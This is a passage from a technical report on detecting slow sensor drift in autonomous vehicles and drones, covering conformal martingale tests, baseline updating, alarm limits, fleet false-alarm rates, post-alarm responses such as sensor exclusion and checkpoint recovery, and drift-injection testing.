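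Repeated comparisons also produce more false alarms than a single one, so the limit has to allow for the whole period of operation. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) ran the test on 50 streams without any change and recorded the largest D in each. This method is simple and needs no theory, but 50 streams are too few to set a limit with a very low false-alarm rate. Even a limit equal to the largest of the 50 values leaves about a 2% chance that the next healthy stream will exceed it.

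### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale is a cumulative test that uses only the rank of each new score among reference scores. A martingale is a running total that on average neither rises nor falls, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the stream has changed. If that money grows large, the stream has probably changed.

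For each new frame, the software calculates u, the share of reference scores that lie below the new score. As long as nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages one half. The gambler's money M starts at 1 and changes with every frame:

M(k) = M(k−1) × [1 + λ(u(k) − ½)]

Here λ is the size of the bet, between −2 and 2, which the software has to choose before it knows u. A positive λ bets on rising scores and a negative one on falling scores. In healthy operation the factor in brackets averages exactly 1, so no way of choosing λ makes money on average. With a fixed λ of 1, five frames might look like this:

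| Frame | u | Factor | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 2.85 |

The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability that the designer accepts. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α in a healthy stream is at most α, no matter how long the monitor runs. For α = 1%, the limit is 100. If the scores have risen by three quarters of a standard deviation, u averages 0.70, M typically grows by about 17% per frame, and the alarm sounds after about 30 frames.

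This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, which limits only the average rate of false alarms. The martingale also does not require Gaussian noise or a known variance.

However, a fixed bet has the serious weakness that it reacts slowly to drift after a long healthy period. In healthy operation, M averages 1 across many runs, but in a typical run it shrinks by about 4% per frame, and a few runs with large values keep the average at 1. After 1,000 healthy frames, M is so small that it needs almost 300 frames of drift to recover before it can climb towards the limit. Most drift will be detected with such a delay, because a vehicle is usually healthy for a long time before a sensor starts to drift.

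Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address this by dividing the starting money among many gamblers. Each begins to bet its share at its own starting time, so a gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. They tested the method on simulated scores, including ramps that began after 4,000 healthy readings. The table gives the median detection delay over 100 runs, with a false-alarm probability of 5%. The two older methods learn the size of a single bet as they go.

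| Drift per reading, in standard deviations | New method, fixed reference | Older method, fixed reference | Older method, growing reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 88 readings | 179 | 197 |
| 0.03 | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

When the drift began immediately, all three methods detected it about equally fast. The new method therefore removes most of the extra delay caused by a long healthy period. Liu and colleagues prove that any test that limits the chance of a false alarm over unlimited time must have some delay, which grows with the logarithm of the length of the healthy period.

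When the new method raised its alarm, the scores had shifted by 2.4 standard deviations for the fastest ramp and 1.3 for the slowest. Even the slowest ramp is fast for sensor drift. At one reading per second, it shifts the scores by one standard deviation in just over a minute. The paper's theory of detection delays covers only sudden changes, so the evidence on ramps comes from the simulations alone.

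Memory could also limit the method on a vehicle, because memory use grows with the square of the number of readings. With the algorithm that is faster for long runs, a computer with 32 GiB of memory can handle about 20,000 readings, or five and a half hours at one reading per second.

### Refinements to the betting test

The calculation is exactly fair only if the reference scores represent healthy operation perfectly. If 1,000 reference scores happen to be slightly too low, u will average slightly more than one half indefinitely, and M can grow even though nothing has changed. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) solves this by reducing the return on every bet slightly, by enough to cover the likely error of the reference. This paper is the source of the older fixed-reference method in the table, and Liu and colleagues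 keep the reduction.

The tax makes the test insensitive to very small changes. With 2,000 reference scores and the settings in Liu and colleagues' simulations, it cancels the gain from any shift smaller than about a tenth of a standard deviation. A drift that keeps growing will eventually pass this level, but one that stops below it will probably never trigger the alarm.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids the tax by calculating the exact probability of each rank from the ranks so far. If many earlier scores have fallen between two reference scores, that gap is probably wide, and the next score is more likely to fall there too. In the paper's simulations, the test reached an 80% detection rate sooner than Shaer and colleagues' method in every setting that both papers used.

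Kuang and Xia also point out that such a test misses changes that affect high and low scores equally. If the spread of the scores doubles but their middle doesn't change, u still averages one half. So they add a second gambler who bets on how far u lies from one half, and average the two gamblers' totals. In the worst case this halves the money, which delays the alarm only slightly.

The Python library MAPIE has ready-made versions of such tests. Its tutorial *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* applies two of them to an abrupt change and a "subtle" one. The subtle change is a small fixed shift that starts halfway through the data, so it is a step rather than a ramp.

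All the conformal tests assume that healthy readings are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Frames from a moving vehicle violate this assumption badly. A drive through a long tunnel produces hundreds of similar, slightly unusual frames in a row, which can push M to its limit even when every sensor is healthy. Using only frames far apart in time helps, but no sampling interval removes the effect of a whole afternoon of rain.

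### The baseline problem

Every monitor in this section compares current behaviour with a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. Teams have to decide whether to update the baseline, and slow drift makes either choice risky.

If the software updates the baseline as a running average in which each new score has a weight of 0.001, that weight acts like the gain of a fusion filter. As in the filter, the difference between new scores and the baseline settles at the drift per reading divided by the weight. For the dirty lens, which drifts by 0.0001 standard deviations per reading, the difference is 0.1 standard deviations. The baseline follows the drift in the scores almost as closely as the filter in the lane example follows the drifting position sensor.

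A baseline that keeps all old scores and adds every new one behaves differently. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) splits the rank of a new score into one part from before the change and one from after it. If T healthy scores come first and all later ones lie above them, the average rank of the newest score after ℓ changed readings is roughly

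u ≈ (T + ℓ/2) / (T + ℓ)

With 1,000 healthy scores, u starts close to 1, then falls to 0.75 after another 1,000 readings and to 0.55 after 9,000. Shaer and colleagues call this effect test-time contamination. It hides a fault that appears and then stays constant, such as a bent bracket. A fault that keeps growing remains visible for longer, because each new score is still higher than most of the old ones. That may be why, in Liu and colleagues' simulations, the method with a growing reference was only 10% to 16% slower than the older method with a fixed reference.

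A fixed baseline avoids these problems but raises alarms at harmless changes. If a team records the baseline in May, the monitor may report every camera in the fleet when the leaves fall, because the images have changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal martingales can't in general separate harmful changes from harmless ones. They also missed harmful changes; in one simulation, only a small fraction of the runs detected a change that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

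*WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild changes, raises an alarm at severe ones and helps to find the cause. This is sensible for most software but needs care with slow drift. Because the drift is mild at every step, the monitor might keep adapting to it and never raise an alarm.

A team can reduce the problem by updating the baseline only when other evidence shows that the sensors are healthy, for example after washing the lenses and checking the alignment against a target. It can keep separate baselines for day, night and rain. It should also keep the oldest baseline and compare each new one with it, because small updates can add up to a large change that is missed when each baseline is compared only with the previous one.

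The choice of score matters at least as much. A novelty score for camera images changes with the scenery, weather and time of day. The angle between where the camera and the lidar place the same object changes much less with these conditions, and diagnostic graphs already use such comparisons.

### High-frequency power in the velocity estimate

A monitor can track the state estimate instead of the inputs. Lanegger and colleagues noticed that human operators can often tell from a plot that an estimator is about to fail, and looked for a signal that would let software do the same. When an inertial unit and another sensor give conflicting measurements, the estimator tends to jump back and forth between them, so its velocity estimate jitters at a higher frequency than the robot's own movements.

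The monitor calculates how much power the last second of the velocity estimate contains at each frequency. It raises an alarm if the total power above a cut-off frequency exceeds a limit. It can be used without knowledge of the sensors or the algorithm.

The team tested this on 23 minutes of outdoor drone flight. Three onboard estimators combined the inertial unit with a lidar, a camera and a radar respectively. Since there was no exact record of the drone's movements, the team compared the estimators with each other in 0.1-second windows. If two agreed on the velocity to within 0.2 m/s and the third did not, it counted the third as failing. It labelled unclear cases by hand. This gave about 17 minutes of healthy data and 1.5 minutes of failures.

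| Estimator | Failures found, limit tuned on labelled failures | Correct alarms | Failures found, limit set from healthy data only | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and inertial | 58% | 84% | 57% | 86% |
| Camera and inertial | 60% | 71% | 45% | 84% |
| Radar and inertial | 51% | 61% | 53% | 58% |

(The paper's summary gives the ranges as 51% to 58% of failures found and 60% to 84% correct alarms, which doesn't quite fit its own figure for the camera.)

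These results are good for a method that treats the estimator as a black box, and they suggest that a team can set the limit without collecting any failure data. But the monitor misses roughly half of the failing data. With the limit set from healthy data, 1.5% of the healthy data also exceeds it, or about nine seconds of false alarms in every ten minutes of normal flight. That is too much for an alarm that ends a mission without any other confirmation.

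The drop for the camera-based estimator, from 60% to 45%, matters most for slow drift. Lanegger and colleagues attribute the low figure to the fact that this estimator tends to degrade gradually, while the others tend to fail abruptly. They also say that smooth or slowly accumulating drift often leaves little trace at high frequencies.

In the lane example, a position error that grows by 0.05 m per second appears in the velocity estimate as a constant error of 0.05 m/s. The power calculation first subtracts the average from each stretch of data, which removes a constant error completely. If the position error accelerates at 0.001 m/s², the velocity error changes by 0.001 m/s during the one-second window. That adds a power of less than 10⁻⁷ m²/s², most of it at low frequencies. Even the lowest alarm limit in the study, 5 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s² for the camera-based estimator, is about 60 times higher.

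The labels would miss slow drift too. The team allowed estimators to differ by 0.2 m per second, so data with a drift of only 0.05 m per second would have been labeled healthy. And where bias states absorb the drift, measurements from the inertial unit and the other sensor no longer disagree, so nothing causes the jitter.

### Critical slowing down in damaged drones

Another warning sign comes from research on ecosystems and the climate. A stable system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance. As it approaches the point where it becomes unstable, it returns more and more slowly, which scientists call critical slowing down. The simplest model of this is

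x(k+1) = φ x(k) + noise

where x is the deviation from the normal state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step. With φ at 0.5, a disturbance has almost vanished after five steps. With φ at 0.9, more than half of it is still there, and at 1 it never fades. In this model φ equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next, so software can estimate it from ordinary operating data without a model of the vehicle.

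van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, tested this on drones at Delft University of Technology, together with researchers from Wageningen University. They trimmed one propeller blade by 10% or 15% and flew the drone in hover, in circles and around the corners of a box, partly in the wind of a large fan. With a blade shortened by 30%, the drone could not fly stably. At 15% it lost control occasionally, during demanding manoeuvres.

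The team calculated the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds over 0.6-second windows in 247 flights of about a minute each, then took the median for each rotor in each flight. When they compared medians from damaged and undamaged flights in pairs, the damaged flight had the higher median in 76% of pairs at 15% damage and 59% at 10% damage, where chance would give 50%. The effect is real but small, so a single flight provides little evidence of 10% damage. Wind also raised the autocorrelation, which made moderate damage hard to distinguish from the effect of wind.

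The method also worked on a second drone with different control software, which could still hover with 55% of a blade missing. It revealed unintended weaknesses as well. Damage to the rear rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, most likely because the battery sits at the back and the rear rotors carry more load.

The study measures how close a drone is to instability, not sensor drift. A drone can remain stable while drift in its position estimate carries it into a wall. In a linear control loop, a constant sensor error changes where the vehicle settles but not how quickly it recovers from disturbances, so the autocorrelation stays the same. The study also removes slow trends from the rotor speeds before calculating the autocorrelation.

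The method could still help late in a drift, if the wrong estimate has pushed the vehicle into a condition that is hard to control. One example might be an aircraft that flies too slowly because its airspeed reading has drifted upwards, but the study didn't test such a case. Even then, the signal wouldn't show the cause or how close the vehicle is to losing control, as van Beers and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs a baseline from healthy flight, so a drone that was already close to instability when the team recorded the baseline would look normal.

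### Which monitors have been tested on slow drift

Only the conformal martingales have results for errors that grew at a set rate, and those results come from simulated scores. Some estimator failures in the flights by Lanegger and colleagues also developed gradually, but at uncontrolled rates.

| Monitor | What the tests used | Evidence for slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar alignment from apparent motion (Tahiraj and colleagues) | Fixed errors of 0.5 to 5 degrees, added to real recordings | None for growing or smaller errors |
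| Conformal martingales (Liu and colleagues) | Sudden shifts and ramps in simulated scores, sudden corruption of real images | Good for fairly fast ramps, untested on real sensors |
| High-frequency power (Lanegger and colleagues) | Real estimator failures in flight | Weak, with gradual failures missed more often |
| Critical slowing down (van Beers and colleagues) | Fixed levels of blade damage in real flights | None, because it measures stability |

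The type of change matters when interpreting the results on real images. Liu and colleagues fed a classifier 8,000 clean photographs and then switched to heavily corrupted ones. Their method detected 82% of these changes within 100 images. Dirt on a lens may take days to cause the same level of corruption, and the baseline, weather and season can all change in that time.

A conformal martingale could be a promising way to detect alignment drift if it monitored the signed angle between the camera's and the lidar's positions for the same object, with reference data from just after a calibration. A growing misalignment pushes this angle steadily in one direction, while most changes of scenery do not. None of these studies tested this combination, so a team using it would have to measure its false-alarm rate and detection delay on its own recordings.

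## Setting alarm limits and deciding what the system does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if enough time remains to act on it. Designers therefore first work out how large an error the system can tolerate and how long the response takes. Together, these determine the latest moment at which an alarm is still useful.

### From harm to an alert limit

The alert limit is the largest error that is tolerable without an alarm. A car becomes dangerous when it leaves its lane while its estimate still places it inside. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated how large an error can be before this happens. On a straight road,

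lateral alert limit = (lane width − vehicle width) / 2

A US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and a large passenger vehicle is 2.1 m wide, which leaves a margin of 0.75 m on each side when the vehicle is centered. Bends reduce this to 0.72 m, because a straight vehicle takes up more width in a curved lane. On narrow local streets the margin is 0.33 m. Reid and colleagues reserve part of each margin for heading errors, and so allow a position error of up to 0.57 m on freeways and 0.29 m on local streets.

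Other kinds of transport allow larger errors. Reid and colleagues list limits of 35 m vertically for one type of airport approach, 20 m for controlling trains along a track and 2.5 m for telling parallel tracks apart. The limit can also differ by direction. The European Space Agency's *Integrity applied to cars* (2020) describes a test car whose alert zone is longer than it is wide, with dimensions guided by the local speed limit.

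An alarm limit also needs an allowed probability of failure. Reid and colleagues start from a target of two fatal crashes per ten billion miles, about a hundredth of today's US rate. They assume that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash. They then assign half of the allowed failure rate to the driving software, and a tenth of that half to localization. This allows one localization failure per billion miles, or one per 100 million hours at 10 miles per hour.

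The alert limit should depend on how large an error would cause harm, even if the sensors cannot meet that limit. In *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a horizontal limit of 15 m on two drives in Hong Kong. The protection level, the calculated bound on the undetected error, was below that limit 88% of the time on the more open route and 21% of the time between tall buildings. Even on the open route, the typical horizontal error was almost 8 m, so the car could not have driven with this equipment under a limit of 0.57 m.

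### The latest useful alarm

Take an alert limit of 3 m for the vehicle in the lane. Under the usual drift of 0.05 m per second, the estimate stays about four seconds behind the sensor's error, so it is wrong by 3 m after 64 seconds. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m per second, needs one second to confirm an alarm and five more to brake to a stop. The alarm then has to come within 58 seconds:

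latest alarm = time at which the error reaches the alert limit − response time

| Test | Average time to alarm | Error of the estimate by then | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on single innovations | No dependable alarm | – | No |
| CUSUM on the innovations | 6 minutes | 17 m | No |
| Signed average over 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 22 m | No |
| Sum of squared innovations | Over 2.5 hours | 466 m | No |
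| Fixed limit on the difference from an accurate reference | 88 s | 4.2 m | No |
| Likelihood test, accurate reference | 30 s | 1.3 m | Yes |
| Likelihood test, reference wandering by 0.02 m per second | 36 s | 1.6 m | Yes |
| Likelihood test, reference wandering by 0.1 m per second | 107 s | 5.1 m | No |
| Solution separation with two position sensors | 44 s | 1.0 m | Yes |

Tests that use only the innovations fall far short of meeting a 3 m limit, so the vehicle needs a second source of position. CUSUM might suit a train with a 20 m limit.

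The average time to alarm is also too lenient a measure, because many alarms come later than average. To reach a 99.9% chance of an alarm, the likelihood test needs 45 seconds with an accurate reference, which is still in time, and about 59 seconds with the slightly wandering reference, which is just too long. Solution separation needs about 72 seconds, but it has almost two minutes because its estimate drifts only half as fast.

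Faster drift leaves less time to detect it. At 0.3 m per second, an alarm must come within about 8 seconds to be useful, but even the likelihood test with an accurate reference takes about 9 seconds on average. A designer therefore has to check the whole range of plausible drift rates, including those just too slow for the gate to catch.

These calculations leave out the estimate's noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.4 m. Solution separation accounts for noise through its protection level, which was 2.3 m in the two-sensor example. That leaves 0.7 m for further drift during the response. At half the usual rate, the drift takes 28 seconds to cover that distance.

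Some requirements limit the time to detection. In a USAFA student navigation project, the system must detect a fault within 5 seconds, and the true error may exceed the protection level without an alarm for at most 1 second. The lane vehicle's sensor drifts only 0.25 m in 5 seconds, so the 5-second limit would be nearly impossible to meet there and would gain little. For slow drift, it makes more sense to limit how large the error can be when the alarm is raised than to limit how long detection can take.

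### False alarms across a fleet

A vehicle that runs around the clock and takes one reading per second takes 86,400 readings a day. Even with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per reading, it averages 0.86 false alarms per day, and a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles averages 864.

If we assume that a real drift occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, the same fleet has 2.4 per day. Fewer than three alarms in a thousand would then be real, and staff who check them would soon expect every alarm to be false. If each alarm stopped a vehicle in traffic, the monitor could easily cause more harm than it prevented.

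To limit false alarms to one per day across the whole fleet, the false-alarm probability has to fall to about 1.2 in 100 million per reading. A fixed limit on the difference from the reference then has to rise from 4.42 to 5.7 m, which delays its alarm from 88 to 114 seconds. The likelihood test slows only from 30 to 35 seconds.

A team can check such a low rate on the fleet's own recordings, since 1,000 vehicles log 24,000 hours of operation every day.

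A system can also use two thresholds. The lower one triggers a minor, reversible action, such as slowing down or switching on another sensor, and the higher one triggers a stop. Hu and colleagues grade their responses similarly. A mismatch in an auxiliary check produces a warning but leaves the protection level valid, while a failed main test withdraws the protection level for that second. The position output continues in both cases.

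### Keeping the suspect sensor

The mildest response is to lower the sensor's weight by raising R, the noise variance the filter assumes for it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a camera in heavy rain. The filter relies more on the radar during the storm, and the camera's weight rises again when its innovations return to normal. The sensor doesn't have to be switched off, and a false alarm does little damage.

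This response can be almost useless against drift. If the lane vehicle raises R tenfold, the gain falls from 0.2 to 0.07, and the estimate lags the drifting sensor by 14 seconds instead of four. After ten minutes, the estimate is wrong by 29.3 m instead of 29.8 m. If the vehicle has a second, healthy position sensor, raising R tenfold for the drifting one cuts that sensor's weight in the position estimate to one eleventh, and the error after ten minutes is 2.7 m. But the software has to identify which of the two sensors is drifting.

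The next option is to estimate the sensor's bias and subtract it. Gammelli and colleagues recommend this when the fault looks more like an offset than like noise. In their example, heat slowly shifts the alignment between a camera and a lidar over several weeks. The filter estimates six extra quantities that describe the misalignment, using points that both sensors detect.

*A switching Kalman filter approach to online mitigation and correction* (Mustaev, Galioto and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that runs several models of a sensor side by side, some of which include a fault. It compares how well each model fits the readings to determine when the sensor became faulty and how to correct it. In simulated balloon flights and shuttle re-entries, the filter recovered the true state even with a large bias.

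Bias estimation keeps the sensor in use, which matters if it is the only one of its kind, but it needs a second measurement to separate the bias from the position. The result also depends on the initial bias value. If the lane vehicle adds a bias state when the alarm sounds after 30 seconds and sets it to zero, the 1.3 m error already in the position estimate stays there, and the filter corrects only later drift.

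### Excluding the sensor or restarting the filter

Exclusion immediately stops the drifting sensor from further corrupting the fused estimate, but it requires a correct diagnosis and enough remaining sensors. A wrong diagnosis removes a healthy sensor and leaves the drifting one in use.

Slow drift can also be too small to trigger exclusion. Hu and colleagues added an error to the measured distance to one GPS satellite, increasing the error by 2 m per second up to 80 m. The position solutions with and without that satellite differed by at most 73% of the threshold, and an earlier check removed a reading only once. The protection levels covered the actual position errors throughout, partly because many other satellites were in view.

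The software also needs a rule for when to use an excluded sensor again. USAFA describes a common one, which is to wait until the sensor's innovations have been normal for some time. After exclusion, however, the filter's uncertainty grows, and the gate usually widens with it. Suppose the lane vehicle excludes its position sensor and returns to a correct estimate, and the sensor's drift stops at 5 m. A gate of three standard deviations would accept the sensor again after about 45 seconds, although it is still wrong by 5 m. The rule should therefore compare the sensor with an independent reference and use a fixed limit.

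Restarting the filter clears false bias estimates and ends a lockout in which the gate rejects correct readings. A restart works only if the new starting values are right. Each DART reset took its velocity from the faulty receiver, and Hitomi's filter formed its false bias estimate just after a restart.

### Continuing for a limited time on inertial sensors

After excluding a sensor, a vehicle can continue on its motion sensors until their error becomes too large. How long this takes depends heavily on the initial error in the estimate. The lane vehicle's motion sensors add 0.04 m² of variance per second. If the estimate is correct at the start, three standard deviations reach the 3 m limit after 21 seconds. If it is already wrong by 1.3 m, that error plus three standard deviations reaches the limit after 4 seconds, which is less than the 6 seconds the vehicle needs to stop.

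The vehicle would do better to keep using the drifting sensor while it brakes. Over six seconds, the drift adds 0.3 m of error, for a total of 2.8 m including three standard deviations of noise, compared with 3.2 m without the sensor. This holds only for a short stop and only if the fault is a slow drift, which the software may not have identified.

### Returning to an uncontaminated estimate

Excluding the sensor leaves in place the error that its drift added to the filter's estimate before the alarm. Hu and colleagues show this for an estimator that keeps the last 15 seconds of data. The estimator can remove a satellite's current measurement exactly, but that satellite's earlier measurements remain, either linked to other quantities in the window or merged into the summary of older data.

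If a healthy position sensor is available, its readings may correct the error without any special step. Suppose the lane vehicle switches to a backup sensor when its estimate is wrong by 1.3 m. With a gain of 0.2, the error falls below 0.1 m after 12 readings. But if the alarm comes only when the estimate is wrong by 17 m, the 3 m gate rejects the healthy backup's readings.

Another way is to go back in time. Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the procedure:

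1. While no test is in alarm, the software regularly saves its state estimate as a checkpoint. It also saves every control command.
2. After an alarm, it selects the newest checkpoint that is older than the detection time, so that the fault has not yet affected it.
3. It calculates forward from there to the present, using the saved commands and the filter's prediction step.
4. It replaces the contaminated parts of the estimate with the result and continues by prediction for as long as the fault lasts.
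5. When the calculated error bound reaches the permitted maximum, the system comes to a safe stop or enters a mode that does not need the sensor.

In a simulated ground robot, using checkpoints gave much smaller errors than an extended Kalman filter without them. But the method is meant mainly for short disturbances, such as tunnels or fog, and assumes quick detection. For slow drift, the checkpoint must predate the drift, which may start minutes before the alarm.

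The recovered position becomes less certain the longer the system has to calculate it forward. For the lane vehicle, its standard deviation is 1.2 m for an alarm after 30 seconds and 3.9 m for an alarm after 370 seconds. Even 1.2 m is too large for a 3 m limit if the designer allows for three standard deviations. The more accurate reference, which wanders by only 0.02 m per second, makes an early alarm possible and also makes recovery work, since the standard deviation after 36 seconds is 0.42 m.

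Software can do better than pure prediction if it has also stored the readings. It can then repeat the calculation without the suspect sensor while still using the healthy ones, as AIME does over its last 30 minutes. Gammelli and colleagues describe a similar buffer for measurements that arrive late, but a buffer for drift would have to be far longer than the one second in their example. Memory is rarely an obstacle. For a filter with 24 quantities, storing one estimate per second for half an hour, including variances and correlations, takes less than 5 MB, excluding the raw readings.

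After an alarm, a system can replace its main filter's estimate with one from a spare filter. *Low-Cost Inertial Aiding for Deep-Urban Tightly-Coupled Multi-Antenna Precise GNSS* (2022) describes a car whose main filter uses the carrier wave of the satellite signals. This gives very precise positions, but the software has to work out a whole number of wavelengths, and a wrong number contaminates the estimate. The spare filter runs in parallel and never uses those whole numbers. If the main filter's innovations look wrong over a window of time, the software replaces that filter's entire estimate with the spare's, which is less certain but unaffected by wrong whole numbers.

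The spare can lose this independence because the software occasionally copies the main estimate into it to keep it accurate. The software does this only if four conditions suggest that the main filter is healthy, and two of them require small squared innovations. That may be a good test for wrong wavelengths, but in the lane example the drift raises the average squared innovation by only 6%, so a similar rule could easily let the drift into the spare. A spare meant to protect against drift should never receive anything from a filter that uses the suspect sensor.

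### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance pairs a capable system that nobody can fully verify with a simple one whose behavior engineers can prove. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks the system during operation and switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. The simple controller may drive slowly or just brake.

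The system must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Engineers can calculate the set of states from which recovery is possible either in advance or during operation. A set calculated in advance needs little onboard computing, but it has to be cautious, which causes unnecessary interventions. A set calculated during operation fits the situation better but takes more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two by preparing most of the calculation in advance. In its tests, the vehicle stayed within 1.0 m of its path, with an average of one intervention per run, none longer than about a second.

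Such a guarantee covers the controller, but it relies on the state estimate. If the estimate is wrong by 0.7 m sideways, a monitor with a 1.0 m limit may allow the vehicle to be 1.7 m off its path. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) says the safety of such a switch depends on which faults the monitor covers, how fast it switches, what the fallback can do and whether the two channels can fail together. They can fail together if they share sensors.

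The fallback must therefore not depend on the suspect estimate. Engineers can check each fallback mode by listing what it needs:

| Fallback | What it needs | Effect of a wrong position estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes in its lane | Brakes, a gyroscope to keep it straight | Small, but the car stops in traffic |
| Car pulls over | Position relative to the road edge | It may hit a barrier, unless a camera finds the edge |
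| Drone lands where it is | Height above ground | It lands, possibly on people |
| Drone flies back to its start | Position and heading | It may arrive somewhere else |
| Drone cuts its motors | Certainty that the ground below is empty | It may fall outside the safe area |

Aircraft have the hardest choice because they can't just stop. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026, in *The Conversation*) discusses a light show in Sydney at which almost 90 drones fell into the harbour, an accident blamed on radio interference. An aircraft in trouble has to find possible landing places, choose the least risky and reach it. If its position estimate has drifted, a stored list of landing places may lead it to the wrong spot, so it needs to see the ground.

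Independent sensors are only part of the answer, because a fallback also needs thorough testing, as Hitomi's did.

### Handing over to a person

A person can use information that the software doesn't have, such as the view through the windscreen, but needs time to respond. If a driver takes 20 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, the alarm for the lane vehicle must come by 44 seconds instead of 58 to be useful. The likelihood test with an accurate reference has slightly less than a 99.9% chance of raising the alarm by then.

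When the system hands control to a person, it also has to show them something other than the suspect estimate. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted only that estimate. A useful alarm shows the two positions that disagree and identifies the sensors behind each. The vehicle still needs a fallback it can carry out by itself if nobody responds.

### A safety cage for positioning

*A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, presented at the computer safety conference SAFECOMP 2026, describes a supervisor for two separate positioning systems. One uses satellites, and the other calculates the car's motion by using neural networks to match points across successive images from a pair of cameras.

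The supervisor gives each system a weight between 0 and 1. Fixed rules can set the weight to zero, for example if the satellite system's protection level stays above a limit based on road width, or if a camera image freezes for two seconds. If no rule applies, the weight falls gradually as the system's quality indicators get worse. An extended Kalman filter then combines the two positions. If both weights are zero, the supervisor sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller, which has to decide what to do.

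The team tested this in 360 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, with different towns, weather and routes. Each scenario had one fault, which was either too few visible satellites, a black camera image or a frozen one. The table gives the root-mean-square position error over a whole drive.

| Configuration | Median scenario | Mean | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cage | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |
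| Both systems, fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23 m | 660 m |
| Cameras only | 16 m | 68 m | 1,094 m |
| Satellites only | 20 m | 63 m | 3,140 m |

The cage helps most in bad cases, where it cuts the worst error to about an eighth of the fixed-weight result. The cameras alone were better at measuring motion over short distances. Gomez and colleagues chose the cage's settings using some of the test scenarios, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. Even the median error is far above the alert limit for keeping a car in its lane.

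All these faults are sudden, so the tests provide little evidence about slow drift. The design is also weak against slow drift because it compares the satellite system's current protection level with its average over the last 20 steps. If the level doubles over ten minutes, the ratio stays close to 1 and the weight hardly changes. A drift that doesn't affect the protection level would not change the weight at all. The supervisor could address this by also testing how the difference between the two positions grows, although the camera system accumulates errors of its own. Gomez and colleagues plan to add an inertial unit, which would provide a third source.

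### Limits that need no alarm

Some drifts are predictable enough to stop before they matter. If an error grows at a known rate r and the designer allots it a share E of the alert limit, the longest permitted operating time is

T = E / (s r)

where s is a safety factor. Take a car whose clock drifts as fast as the Patriot's, by 3.4 milliseconds per hour. At 20 m per second, this adds 7 cm of position error per hour. With 0.3 m allotted to timing errors and a safety factor of 2, the car has to reset its clock about every two hours. The rate should be the worst that the team has measured, since a typical value would leave half the vehicles with too long a limit.

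Recalibration works the same way over weeks or months, but recalibrating only at fixed intervals is not enough. Gammelli and colleagues point out that temperature changes, wear and even firmware updates can shift a sensor's parameters. A sensible schedule therefore also includes recalibration after every knock, repair and update.

A restart removes errors that have built up in software, such as the Patriot's, but it leaves a sensor's own bias in place and discards any correct estimate of that bias the filter has made. The best time to restart is when the vehicle is standing at an exactly known position, such as a charging dock, which also serves as an independent reference. Averaging 100 independent position readings there reduces the lane vehicle's noise to about 0.09 m, which makes a half-metre offset obvious. The check misses errors that appear only in motion, including those from late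 timestamps.

The vehicle should enforce these limits itself, for example by refusing to start a new trip when a recalibration is overdue.

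## Testing the monitor with injected drift and judging the evidence

Real drifts are too rare to test a monitor with. If one starts every 10,000 hours of operation, a vehicle that runs around the clock has one about every 14 months. Testers therefore add an artificial error to a healthy sensor's readings before the readings reach the fusion filter, and record when the monitor raises an alarm. A run counts as a miss if the estimate's error reaches the alert limit before the system has had time to respond to an alarm.

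### Recordings and closed loops

The easiest way to test the monitor is to add errors to recorded data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit with 94 routines for corrupting camera, lidar and radar recordings. Each routine has four levels of severity, and the toolkit labels every frame with the fault it contains. It schedules faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. Four levels can at best approximate gradual drift in coarse steps, so a tester who wants a smooth ramp would probably have to extend the routines.

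Recordings contain real noise and reflections, but the recorded vehicle can't react to an injected drift. Its true path is fixed, so the drift pushes the estimated position off the road while the vehicle stays on it. In operation, the controller steers to keep the estimate on the planned path, which takes the vehicle itself off the road. A check that the estimated position lies on the road would therefore raise an alarm in the replay but not in operation.

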